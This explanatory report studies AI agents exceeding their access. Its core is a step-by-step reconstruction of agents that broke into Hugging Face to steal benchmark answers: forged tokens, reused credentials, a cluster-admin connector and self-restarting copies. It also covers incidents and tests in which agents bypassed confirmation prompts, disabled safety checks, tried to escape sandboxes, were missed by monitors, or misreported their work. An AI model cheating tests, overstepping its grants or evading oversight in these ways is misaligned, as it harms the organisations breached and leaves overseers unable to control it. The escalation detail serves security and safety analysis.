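Separation of duties depends on each agent's effective reach, R*. Suppose a payment needs two steps, x and y. Even if no agent's granted permissions, R₀, include both steps, an agent whose R* includes both could complete the payment alone. *Practical Safety in Flexible Access Control Models* (2001) similarly treats proof that rights can't leak as necessary for ensuring that a system enforces separation of duties.

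In the simplest failure, therefore, an agent prepares a request under its own identity and approves it with a credential it has found. A company can also cause this failure by giving one agent both jobs. The requester may also supply all the evidence, as in Parisel's example, so that a properly working approver still reaches the decision the requester wants.

A subtler failure occurs when both agents run on the same model. Suppose one agent proposes a bad payment once in every hundred requests, and the approving agent misses one bad payment in twenty. If their mistakes are independent, one request in 2,000 leads to a bad payment. If the flaw that makes the first agent propose the payment also makes the second accept it, the rate is one in a hundred, and the approval step prevents no bad payments. Real pairs of agents presumably fall between these extremes. Parisel's graph cannot record that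 two agents run on the same model, so it would treat them as separate parties.

Different models can fail together too if the same text reaches both. Chu notes that in many systems, agents carry out a coordinating agent's instructions without checking them independently. A compromised agent can also pass malicious instructions to others in its ordinary messages. Verifying who sent a message doesn't help, because the sender is genuine. Chu also describes agents that coordinate through true statements. Each statement is harmless on its own, so a human supervisor would have little reason to question it.

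An approval is most useful when the approver runs on a different model, gets its evidence from a source the requester can't edit, and has credentials the requester can't reach. *Conflux* goes further and doesn't count a label supplied by a model as an approval. But someone still has to set up these safeguards, and anyone who can reconfigure both the requesting and approving agents can get around them. This is one reason administrator systems are such useful shortcuts.

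### From a possible path to an actual one

Parisel writes that finding a path in the graph doesn't establish malicious intent or show that anyone has carried out the steps. The model doesn't represent time, conditional approvals or delays in revocation, so a link in the graph might close before an agent could use it. The agent would also have to find the path, which in the four-permission example means discovering facts that no single employee knows.

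Parisel's company is invented and Snyder's graphs are abstract, so neither shows how often real companies contain such paths. Security companies that sell software to draw these graphs from a customer's cloud accounts and staff directory are well placed to count paths, but they benefit if the count looks alarming. A claim that most companies have a path to an administrator means little unless it states where the path starts, how many steps it has, and whether anybody tested them. GitGuardian's retest of leaked credentials is more useful in this respect because it checked one kind of link. Testing of whole sequences is incomplete. According to Chu, none of the surveyed benchmarks covers attacks that build up across separate sessions.

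Long paths are also less likely to succeed. If an agent has a 70% chance of completing each of four steps, it completes all four only about 24% of the time. But a company may contain many paths. If there are ten independent paths of this length and the agent can keep trying after a failure, the chance that at least one works is about 94%. If its first failure alerts someone who withdraws its access, the chance stays at 24% however many paths there are. The skeptic's reply is therefore strongest in companies where a failed step leads to the agent losing access.

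*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a real deployment in which the failures had no such consequences. After reading routine content that was not an attack, an agent tried to install some software. A confirmation prompt stopped the first attempt, so the agent tried again with an option that skips the prompt, which installed 107 add-ons and overwrote a registry. It then installed software for the whole system, tried and failed to set up a login, and finally attempted an installation that needed administrator rights. This took about nine minutes. After each technical failure, the agent tried a more privileged operation, and nothing was monitoring or restricting its commands.

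The agent's lack of administrator rights finally stopped it. This supports the skeptic's view that an ordinary permission limit can end a chain, but the agent had already moved from changing one project to changing the whole machine. It was also only trying to install software and wasn't looking for another way to become an administrator, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face found one.

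## How far did agents get with credentials they found at Hugging Face?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face expanded their access one step at a time. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions they took between July 9 and July 13. OpenAI's August technical report draws on the company's own records of the same agents. The two accounts agree on the main steps but differ on some times and details, and both companies have reputations at stake.

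OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face concludes that the agents guessed it might host the test's solutions and broke in to steal them, according to a summary quoted by the security writer Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI agrees that they were trying to cheat. Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved any of a group of 198, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in an OpenAI server that supplies software packages, and then went looking for answers.

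### From a user's token to a production worker

No one had granted the agents access at Hugging Face. On July 10 one of them found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset, checked that they allowed writing, and posted them on a message board that other agents could read. Such a token lets its holder act as the user, for example by publishing a dataset under that user's name. Anyone can open a Hugging Face account and publish a dataset, so the tokens probably saved the agents from having to sign up but gave them little that the public couldn't get.

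Hugging Face runs programs called workers on its production machines to open the datasets that users publish. Early on July 11, an agent published a dataset that caused a worker to return private settings from its environment, including production credentials. Those credentials were on the message board within half an hour, but the agents still couldn't run anything at Hugging Face. Eleven hours later, they exploited a second flaw to run a command on a worker. They eventually ran code on 41 workers, where a script checked a public dataset for new instructions every five seconds.

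The agents used software flaws to cross this first boundary, but credentials mattered much more afterwards. SANS Internet Storm Center writes that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run code. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a digest of the timeline by an Italian IT company, the agents' main techniques for moving around inside relied on identities rather than exploits.

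### What a worker's identities allowed

Hugging Face runs its services on clusters, groups of machines that one control system manages. A worker needs an identity to communicate with the rest of its cluster, and the agents could use any identity they found there.

One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, took temporary credentials that identified it as the machine hosting a worker. With them, it could look up that machine and the worker's container, the isolated environment the worker ran in. The agent then asked for a wider list of what the cluster was running and for the cluster's stored secrets, but the cluster refused both requests, as a skeptic would expect.

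Agents running on OpenAI's research prototype got around this limit. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, they obtained tokens for a storage component's accounts, which had permission to create containers anywhere in the cluster. They created a container with access to its host machine's entire disk and used it to take full control of the machine. OpenAI confirms this for at least one production machine. Both noze and trackr.live describe copies of the agents' program running on eleven machines and restarting themselves, so deleting the containers would not have removed the agents.

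The two results are compatible because the machine's own identity had narrow permissions, but an agent on a worker could also obtain an identity with much broader ones. Reviewers who checked only the machine's own identity would have concluded that least privilege was applied and missed the broader access available from the worker.

### One credential for many clusters

By that evening the agents could read secrets stored in the cluster. One stored object contained 136 keys, according to trackr.live, and one was the credential for a shared connector, an internal tool for managing access to Hugging Face's clusters. OpenAI reports that an agent read this credential shortly before midnight and used it to list about 54 destinations that the tool advertised. Hugging Face's timeline, as relayed by noze, gives an earlier time, 22:43 UTC.

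The connector's account belonged to the system:masters group, whose members can do anything in a cluster. This was unintended, and noze attributes it to a provisioning error. According to Trackr.live, Hugging Face said the agent had administrator rights on two clusters within one second.

The separation between clusters should have kept the break-in inside the first one. It failed because three weaknesses combined:

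- The connector used the same credential across clusters, so a copy stolen from one worked in others.
- A copy was stored where the agents could read it, in a cluster they had already entered.
- The account had far more power than its job required.

Removing any one of these would have helped. If each cluster had used a separate credential, the stolen one would have worked only where the agents already were. If the credential had carried fewer rights, the agents might have been able to see which clusters existed but not change them. In the reach calculation, segmentation removes rules that lead from one cluster to another, and this credential restored several of them at once.

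OpenAI describes more limited access. It calls the first use of the credential "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" and confirms administrator-level control of one connected cluster. But it also reports that early on July 12 the agents created a container with access to the underlying machine in a separate cluster, and another container in a second one, so they could do more than read. OpenAI confirms that the agents went from one worker to this level of access in under 13 hours. Neither company reports that the agents administered all 54 destinations.

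The connector shows why the average number of systems opened per compromised system can be misleading. Most of the 41 workers gave access to little else, while one key opened several clusters.

### Other keys among the stored secrets

The agents also collected many other credentials. The table shows the most useful ones, as OpenAI and noze describe them.

| Credential | What it gave the agents | What they did with it |
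|---|---|---|
| Key for signing access tokens | The ability to make valid tokens of their own | Downloaded a 731 MB private file from a user's account |
| Key to the company's private network | A connection to a network with 181 enrolled devices | Got past the network protections around the source code |
| Key to the code repositories | Permission to read and change source code | Copied four private repositories and proposed a change to one |
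| Three types of messaging token | Access to the company's messaging platform | Confirmed that the tokens worked |

The signing key let the agents cross the boundary between tenants, because systems that check access tokens look for a valid signature and the agents could now produce one. They used a forged token to fetch a file belonging to CyberGym, another security test, from a user's private storage. The same method would presumably have worked on other users' private files.

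The network key and the code key resemble the pairs of permissions in the office-agent example. Hugging Face accepted connections to its source code only from inside its private network, so the code key was of limited use to an outsider. The network key let the agents into the network but didn't give them permission to read the code. With both keys, they downloaded the repositories shortly after midnight on July 13.

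By then the agents had also taken production database credentials, a cloud service account key and dozens of keys for other companies' services. OpenAI does not describe any attack on the companies that issued those keys.

### Accounts at other companies

Some of the credentials came from outside Hugging Face. On July 9 an agent searching an archive of a public text-sharing site found a leaked login for a customer's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The customer used the company's service to store software. Agents uploaded their first file 45 minutes later, and until July 13 they used the account to store stolen credentials and attack material. OpenAI found no evidence that they affected anything at Organization 1 outside this account.

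The agents entered a second customer's environment without a login. The customer's CyberGym application, hosted by the cloud computing company Modal, required no authentication. The agents exploited the application, took full control of its container, and used the container as their base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal says that its platform and the isolation between its customers held.

The agents also sent requests through public services, including one that takes screenshots of web pages. OpenAI's report also mentions that they used leaked credentials to query other companies' APIs, but gives few details.

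As far as anyone has found, the agents got no further than one customer's access at both Modal and Organization 1, so separation between tenants held there, but it failed at Hugging Face. The agents did not try equally hard everywhere, because they were after Hugging Face's files and needed the other accounts only for storage and computing power. The outcome at Modal and Organization 1 is therefore weaker evidence for tenant boundaries than it looks.

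### What ended the intrusion

Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Hugging Face's account in Fortune (2026). The agents took 7,677 of the actions on July 11, or about one every eleven seconds. In the earlier arithmetic, a failed step protects a company only if it makes the agent lose its access. At Hugging Face, thousands of failures did not have that effect. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

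July 11 was a Saturday. Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but noze reports that nothing raised their priority or connected them in time. The agents took their last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut their network access. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff also fixed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked the affected credentials. They changed the alerts so that a serious one now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

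Investigators had difficulty working out which credentials to revoke because the agents had encrypted much of what they sent. noze reports that an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest by reproducing the agents' encryption key. They had first turned to commercial AI models for help, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ran an open model on its own machines.

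These measures ended the agents' access at Hugging Face, so the agents did not have the kind of persistent control that matters for takeover. Their access was also concentrated in one company, and they made no demands. It is unknown how they would have fared against responders who confronted them on the first evening, because they had already copied the files they came for by Monday.

### How much did the agents leave untouched?

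Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its published software was clean. The agents opened only five customer datasets, which appeared to concern the two security tests. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches. They read from an internal database but wrote nothing to it, and noze adds that network records rule out bulk copying.

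On July 13 an agent changed a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, which caused an automated build system to run code that contacted an outside address. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached a release or a production system. According to Noze's digest of the timeline, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized changes or branches in the code. This seems to contradict OpenAI's account, but somebody may have deleted the branch containing the change before the review.

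These findings don't establish the limits of what the agents could have done. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorized package does not mean that nobody had the access to ship one. The agents had permission to change source code and used it in the draft request. We don't know whether a human reviewer would have stopped a well-disguised change, because the agents don't appear to have tried to get one accepted.

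The agents' goal probably explains some of their restraint, because altering a popular public model would not have helped them find test answers. An intruder that wanted lasting control would have had more reason to alter software that Hugging Face's users download, and would have used the administrator rights differently.

Agents moved some private material to public places, although the list of affected customers is short. OpenAI reports that one agent encrypted a 16 MB private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Other agents put stolen production secrets on public pages for each other to collect and decrypt.

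### Would an agent with an ordinary grant have got as far?

Suppose Hugging Face had given an agent a legitimate job repairing datasets that fail to load, with permission to run commands on a single worker. The agent would have started about where the intruders stood on Saturday afternoon, without needing either of the flaws that got them there. It could have reached the storage component's accounts and the stored secrets just as easily. Although its access was scoped to one worker, it could have gone on to reach several clusters, the source code and at least some customers' private files.

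The second half of the intrusion is therefore strong evidence against the claim that boundaries hold whatever an agent tries. It is not quite the complete counterexample described earlier, a chain from a narrow grant to control of a whole organization, because the agents never had a grant and didn't demonstrate control of everything at Hugging Face. We also can't tell from one case how many companies have a credential like the connector's. Noze thinks such misconfigurations are common, but it gives no count and sells support to companies that worry about them.

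An agent deployed for work might not do what these agents did. OpenAI had trained its prototype to be highly persistent, removed the usual safeguards, and given it tasks that called for exploiting software. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models attack infrastructure outside the task during ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and harness from OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on some of the recorded runs. It would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

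These results support the skeptic's point that ordinary deployments are safer, but they are preliminary, cover one kind of task, and come from the company whose products they favor. They are also relative figures, so they don't show how often an agent with ordinary safeguards would still go beyond its access.

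## How often do AI agents go beyond the access they were given?

There doesn't seem to be a published rate of overreach for agents working in customers' companies. The evidence consists of incidents that became known in 2026, a few controlled tests and some internal counts from AI companies. These are hard to compare, partly because "going beyond its access" can mean different things.

### Three ways past a grant

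An agent misuses a grant when it does something that its access formally allows but nobody intended. The hotel agent would do this if it used its permission to search old tickets to collect guests' phone numbers. An agent uses a found credential when a system accepts a password or token that the agent came across but nobody issued to it. An agent defeats a barrier when it gets past something that blocks it, perhaps by exploiting a software flaw, guessing a password or switching off a check.

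When an agent misuses access it was granted, the permissions in its policy still limit the harm. When it uses a credential it found, it can reach more than it was granted, even though every system involved works as designed. When it defeats a barrier, the access control itself has failed.

### What came to light in 2026

Several of the best-documented cases began in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that reached the internet during such tests and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, explains that a misunderstanding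 with Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left a live connection open. The models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests*, the earliest intrusions happened in April, and two of the three organizations had not noticed them.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case five days later. The name of a fictional target in one of Irregular's tests happened to match a real domain. An OpenAI model exploited a basic flaw in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Meta has also confirmed that one of its models got online through a mistake by Irregular. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, the model exploited a flaw in a third-party service and changed a company's internal systems.

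Google disclosed its own incident on September 18. The newsletter AI Central reports that in a May test, a fictional target again shared its domain name with a real company, and a misconfiguration again left the test connected to the internet. Gemini guessed passwords to enter one company's system and used credentials from a public code repository to enter two others.

Three of these four incidents trace back to one testing company, so they are not four independent signs of the same tendency. The models had also been told to attack something that looked much like what they attacked. The incidents are good evidence that models can break into real organizations, but weaker evidence that an agent will ignore limits it understands.

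The Australian case is different because the agent was not in a hacking exercise. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes an OpenAI agent that hacked a national healthcare database while conducting research. According to the newsletter AI Central, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an agent had accessed public and non-public files in the Medicare statistics database and written files to an internal server. AI Central also reports that OpenAI told Australian authorities on September 10, three months after detecting the activity. But California dates the access itself to June in a later lawsuit against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The three months may therefore run from the access. It is unclear how the agent reached the non-public files, so this case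 could belong to any of the three kinds.

CERT-In, India's national computer emergency team, issued an advisory on October 15 after AI developers told it that their models had entered live systems of Indian organizations during research and evaluations. The Indian Express reports that the models accessed business records, including personal data. They got in through credentials and connection settings exposed in application configurations, public code repositories and cloud roles with loose permissions. In one case, agents working with an American company's data reached systems at an IT firm in Noida that did backend work for that company. A senior official said that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that the damage was fairly limited, but CERT-In did not name the developers.

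None of the affected Indian organizations had detected the access themselves. This is worrying, but the cases came from developers' disclosures, so the sample might leave out organizations that caught an agent themselves. Hugging Face, for example, detected its intruders.

Some agents overstepped without breaking into anything. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been using a German software developers' wiki to communicate. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, notes that the agents did not hack such sites and that their behavior was closer to spam, though it violated the instructions for their evaluation.

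### Cases from ordinary work

The PocketOS deletion happened during routine work at a small company, and nobody had asked the agent to attack anything. OpenAI has seen milder overreach by a model its own staff used. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model started a second coding session with the usual safety checks off to use a project-tracking tool, though it could have used the tool without doing so. OpenAI's new safeguards missed the episode when the company replayed it as a test, but OpenAI considered the episode low in severity.

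Paul Cragg, the technology chief of the security firm NormCyber, told ITPro that agents sometimes delete data, change a configuration or bypass a control, and that some of them then report that everything went fine. He gave no figures. If he is right, companies that rely on an agent's own summary of its work will miss some of these cases.

The table sorts the clearer cases by how the agent went further and where it was working.

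| | Tests and research | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Misused a grant | OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a message board | A coding agent wiped a production database against instructions |
| Used a found credential | Gemini at two companies; Claude in January; models in India | The PocketOS agent deleted a database |
| Defeated a barrier | Gemini guessed passwords; OpenAI and Meta models exploited software flaws | One agent skipped a confirmation prompt; OpenAI's coding model started a session without safety checks |

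At work, agents got past barriers by turning off checks, whereas in tests they exploited flaws and guessed passwords. In both settings, they also used credentials they had found. There are too few cases to conclude much from the difference in methods, and testers ask models to hack while employers generally don't.

### How many cases are confirmed?

Developers or governments have confirmed perhaps a dozen individual intrusions. Some counts are much larger, but they include different things.

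OpenAI has been searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for unauthorized activity and has notified more than 100 organizations, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI sends these notices wherever its models may have bypassed security controls, impaired a service or otherwise affected an outside website. The number of notices is therefore not a count of break-ins.

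The largest number comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a late-September Axios report. Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails, hijacking websites, creating message boards and prompting themselves. The total includes both successful and failed attempts, as well as some tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. The total is unconfirmed, and even an exact figure would not be a count of unauthorized access.

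California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, and IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

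### What the controlled tests found

A test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in late July comes closest to measuring how often agents exceed their access on the live internet. Agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. According to OpenAI's account, the prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It did not tell the agents how they could and could not use the internet, which it considers a possible contributing cause of their going out of scope.

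AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, and another developer's models took the rest. In one case, Sol reused a GitHub token that the other developer's agent had left in public, tried to get around account-recovery and request limits, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it opened a server in its test environment to the public internet, with attack code on it, but the setup did not work. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

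With only 122 runs, sampling error alone means the true rate could be roughly 4% to 15%. That range assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't, because Sol found a token another agent had left behind. If one agent's overreach can make the next agent's easier, a rate measured on isolated agents will underestimate overreach where many agents work.

AISI later ran a fully simulated test, which The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed a supply-chain attack (one that tampers with software other people install) in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had requested the attack, and its targets were out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs. The gap may reflect skill as much as inclination, because these rates leave out failed attempts.

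Most employers don't ask their agents to hack anything, so a test of everyday choices is more relevant to them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, health care and coding. Each task came with three tools with narrow privileges and three with broad ones, and any of the six could do the job. For example, an agent asked about a calendar might have one tool that reads only the calendar and another that opens the whole workspace, including email. Two AI models and then human experts checked that every tool was sufficient, although one of those models, GPT-5.2, was also tested in the study.

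Agents had up to five turns, and the narrow tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. Yang and colleagues counted a failure of restraint whenever an agent used a broad tool before trying every narrow one. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

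Most of GPT-5.2's lapses came after something had gone wrong. It went straight to a broad tool in 5 scenarios, tried one narrow tool first in 13, and tried two first in 35. The agent in *Ambient Persuasion* behaved similarly.

The agents in this experiment were allowed to use all six tools, so none went beyond the access they were given. The experiment measures how readily agents use more access than they need, which is a form of misusing granted access. It provides no direct evidence about whether agents use credentials they find or defeat barriers. Its standard may also be too strict, because an engineer who had seen two tools fail with connection errors might reasonably try a different kind of tool.

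### Why the rates are so far apart

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found its first three incidents in six of them, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). Four of the six runs involved the same organization. The overall rate was about one run in 23,500, and the rate in AISI's live test was nearly 2,000 times higher.

Much of this difference comes from what each count includes. Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it had any reason to, and the six it counted are those in which a model entered a real organization's systems. In AISI's test, every agent had an open internet connection and a difficult target, and AISI counted actions as minor as registering an account. Anthropic's lower rate is therefore a poor guide to what agents do when they have both the opportunity and a reason to exceed their access, and AISI's higher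 rate to what they do in ordinary use.

A low rate can still produce many incidents. At the rate of one in 23,500, agents carrying out a million tasks a day would commit about 43 intrusions. Nobody knows whether that rate would apply to ordinary work, where it could be much lower.

Scale also helps explain the tens of thousands of incidents in Mills's report. Her sources pointed out that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage adds up. According to Anthropic documentation she cites, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, an isolated test environment, in 1.5% of adversarial test runs with tasks it couldn't solve without escaping. At that rate, it would take about 670,000 runs to produce 10,000 incidents, so the tens of thousands in her report probably depend on a broader definition of an incident, a great many runs, or both.

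Detection and disclosure reduce the number of cases that reach the public. If *r* is the true rate of overreach, *d* the share of cases that somebody detects and *s* the share of detected cases that somebody discloses, then

reported rate = *r* × *d* × *s*

The lawsuit gives a rough value for *s* at one company. According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, which would make *s* at most 35%. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki episode before outside researchers did. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company has also said that the field has no standard for when and how to report such incidents.

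Changes in *d* and *s* can make overreach appear to increase when it hasn't. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned after Anthropic's July announcement that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Several more developers have since come forward, but some of the new cases surfaced because people started looking. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Outside auditors could make the counts more reliable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to its internal models and systems, and that METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring.

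The test conditions probably push the rate up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that its models were intentionally run without cyber safeguards in both Irregular's and AISI's tests. But those safeguards wouldn't prevent every kind of overreach. A classifier that detects hacking probably wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS agent, which sent a valid deletion command with a valid token. Workplaces may also contain more stray credentials than test environments do.

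OpenAI used a model to monitor tens of millions of real work sessions by its own staff's coding agents, so the resulting figures don't describe its customers' agents. AINews reports that the most common kinds of misbehavior, which include circumventing restrictions and deception, each affected less than 1% of traffic. That could still be many cases, since 1% of 10 million sessions is 100,000. It also isn't a limit on unauthorized access, because getting around a restriction may be trivial or serious. AINews adds that less than 0.1% of agent activity went unmonitored, but that figure presumably excludes the kind of test runs that led to the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI missed those agents' escape. OpenAI's documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that a similar monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

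Surveys of companies don't show how often agents exceed their access either. IBM found that 92% of organizations that had an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls, according to AI Central, but that figure leaves out organizations that had no breach. Many of the breaches also involved employees using AI tools that their employers had not approved, which is a separate problem.

### Finishing a task or seeking power?

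Most of the known cases look like attempts to finish a task. The PocketOS agent was trying to fix a credential mismatch, and the capture-the-flag models were looking for flags. Kobie reports that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed much of the behavior on mistakes that gave agents internet access and on very hard or even impossible tasks that led agents to cheat.

An agent seeking power would take access that no task needed, keep access after the task was over, or hide it for later use. Some recorded behavior resembles this. Sol registered outside accounts, and the agents at Hugging Face installed self-restarting copies of their program. But both actions were useful for the task at hand, so neither is good evidence of a wider aim. AINews reports that OpenAI's monitoring found no scheming or sabotage in real use, though an agent hiding its intentions would be the hardest to detect.

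*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models and showed each tool's privilege level. The rate of over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, about half, while irrelevant labels in the same format produced no such drop. Agents that valued privilege for its own sake should have chosen broad tools at least as often once they could identify them. The drop is therefore indirect evidence, and it suggests that many agents chose broad tools because they expected them to work or didn't notice how much access they carried. A reminder to use the least privilege helped further, but the best configuration still completed only 51.1% of scenarios without a broad tool, up from 18.8%.

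An agent's motive for overstepping matters more for takeover risk than for immediate damage such as a deleted database, because an agent that oversteps to finish a task has no further use for the access once the task is done. But the longer and harder the task, the more access would help the agent. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that the risk "goes up dramatically" when people give an agent a long, difficult task and walk away. An agent told to keep a service online for a year would have a reason to keep any access that helped, and to resist people trying to revoke it. None of these incidents involved a task like that.

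## Why do sign-in systems and administrator consoles matter more than other access?

Whatever an agent's motive for overstepping, the consequences depend on what the extra access lets it reach. A token for a company's sign-in system can give access to the whole company, while a calendar token gives access to only one calendar. Organizations use sign-in systems and administrator consoles because nobody could manage thousands of accounts and laptops one at a time. Together, these systems form the organization's administrative control plane.

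### What happens at sign-in

Suppose Maria, an accountant at the hotel agent's booking company, opens the payroll system. Instead of checking her password itself, the payroll system sends her browser to the company's identity provider, a service such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID. The identity provider checks her password, requires a code from her phone and applies the company's rules, which might block a sign-in from an unknown laptop. It then issues a short statement signed with a private key. The statement identifies her as Maria, lists her as a member of the finance group and expires in an hour. The payroll system checks the signature and lets her in.

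A program signs in much the same way, with a secret or certificate instead of a password. In Entra, a program's identity is called a service principal.

The payroll system has no way of its own to tell who is at the keyboard, so it accepts any statement with a valid signature. Somebody who can change the identity provider's settings has several ways to exploit this:

- Reset Maria's password and register a different phone for her codes.
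- Add their own account to the finance group.
- Add a second secret to a program's identity. The first secret keeps working, so nothing breaks and nobody has a reason to look.
- Connect another identity provider that they run themselves, and set the company's own to accept its statements.

Okta warned its customers about the last method in August 2023. Intruders who had taken over the most powerful administrator accounts at several companies connected an identity provider of their own, then renamed an account there to match whichever employee they wanted to impersonate.

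If A(u) is everything that user u can open, the reach of someone with full control of the identity provider includes

A(u₁) ∪ A(u₂) ∪ … ∪ A(uₙ)

for all n of its users, both people and programs. Systems that keep their own separate accounts fall outside this set. Identity providers also divide administrative work into roles, so that a help-desk employee who can reset Maria's password can't reset a senior administrator's. The claim that an administrator can become anyone is therefore true of the top roles, and of lesser ones only if their limits fail.

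### Consoles that control other machines

A device-management console controls laptops and phones through software on each device, which checks in with the console and carries out instructions such as installing a program, changing a setting or erasing everything. The erase command exists mainly for lost and stolen devices. Companies often promise not to touch personal data on employees' own phones, but Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker* points out that this is usually only a policy, and the software can still do it.

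A virtual-machine manager plays a similar role for servers. One physical server usually runs many virtual machines, each behaving like a separate computer. The manager can stop, copy or delete any of them, and someone who copies a machine's unencrypted disk can read the files without a password for that machine. A software-update system sends out new code, which machines install automatically and often run with full rights.

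Permission to administer one of these systems extends to every machine that takes instructions from it, though the permission looks narrow because it covers one function. Control of one system can also lead to control of another. For example, if the device-management console covers the laptop of the identity provider's administrator, whoever operates the console can run a script on that laptop and use the administrator's session that is already open.

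Attackers already target these systems. *10 Major Cyberattacks And Data Breaches In 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) lists attacks on Ivanti and Fortinet management tools and on Cisco systems that manage company networks. Three larger cases give some idea of how far this kind of access reaches. Two were attacks by people, and the third was an accident.

### MGM Resorts, September 2023

Intruders entered the casino and hotel company MGM Resorts, reportedly after persuading its help desk to reset an employee's login. The ransomware group ALPHV then claimed that it held top-level administrator rights in MGM's Okta system and Microsoft cloud. According to the group, MGM found the group on some of its Okta servers and shut them down, but the group kept its rights and later encrypted more than 100 servers that ran virtual machines. ALPHV made these claims while pressing MGM for a ransom.

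Slot machines and digital room keys stopped working, and staff wrote receipts by hand. MGM said its hotels and casinos were operating normally again after about ten days. It later told investors that the attack had cost its resorts about $100 million in earnings and that the intruders had taken customers' personal data.

If ALPHV's account is right, it kept control after MGM first tried to remove it. But by the end of the second week, any control it still had no longer stopped MGM from running its business. MGM also caused part of the outage itself by taking down systems to get the intruders out. A company can always do this, but when the intruders are in the identity provider, it also locks out the company's own staff.

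### Stryker, March 2026

On March 11, 2026, an attack disrupted the medical device maker Stryker worldwide. A group called Handala claimed responsibility. Unit 42 (2026), the threat-research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that intelligence analysts regard Handala as a front for Iran's intelligence ministry.

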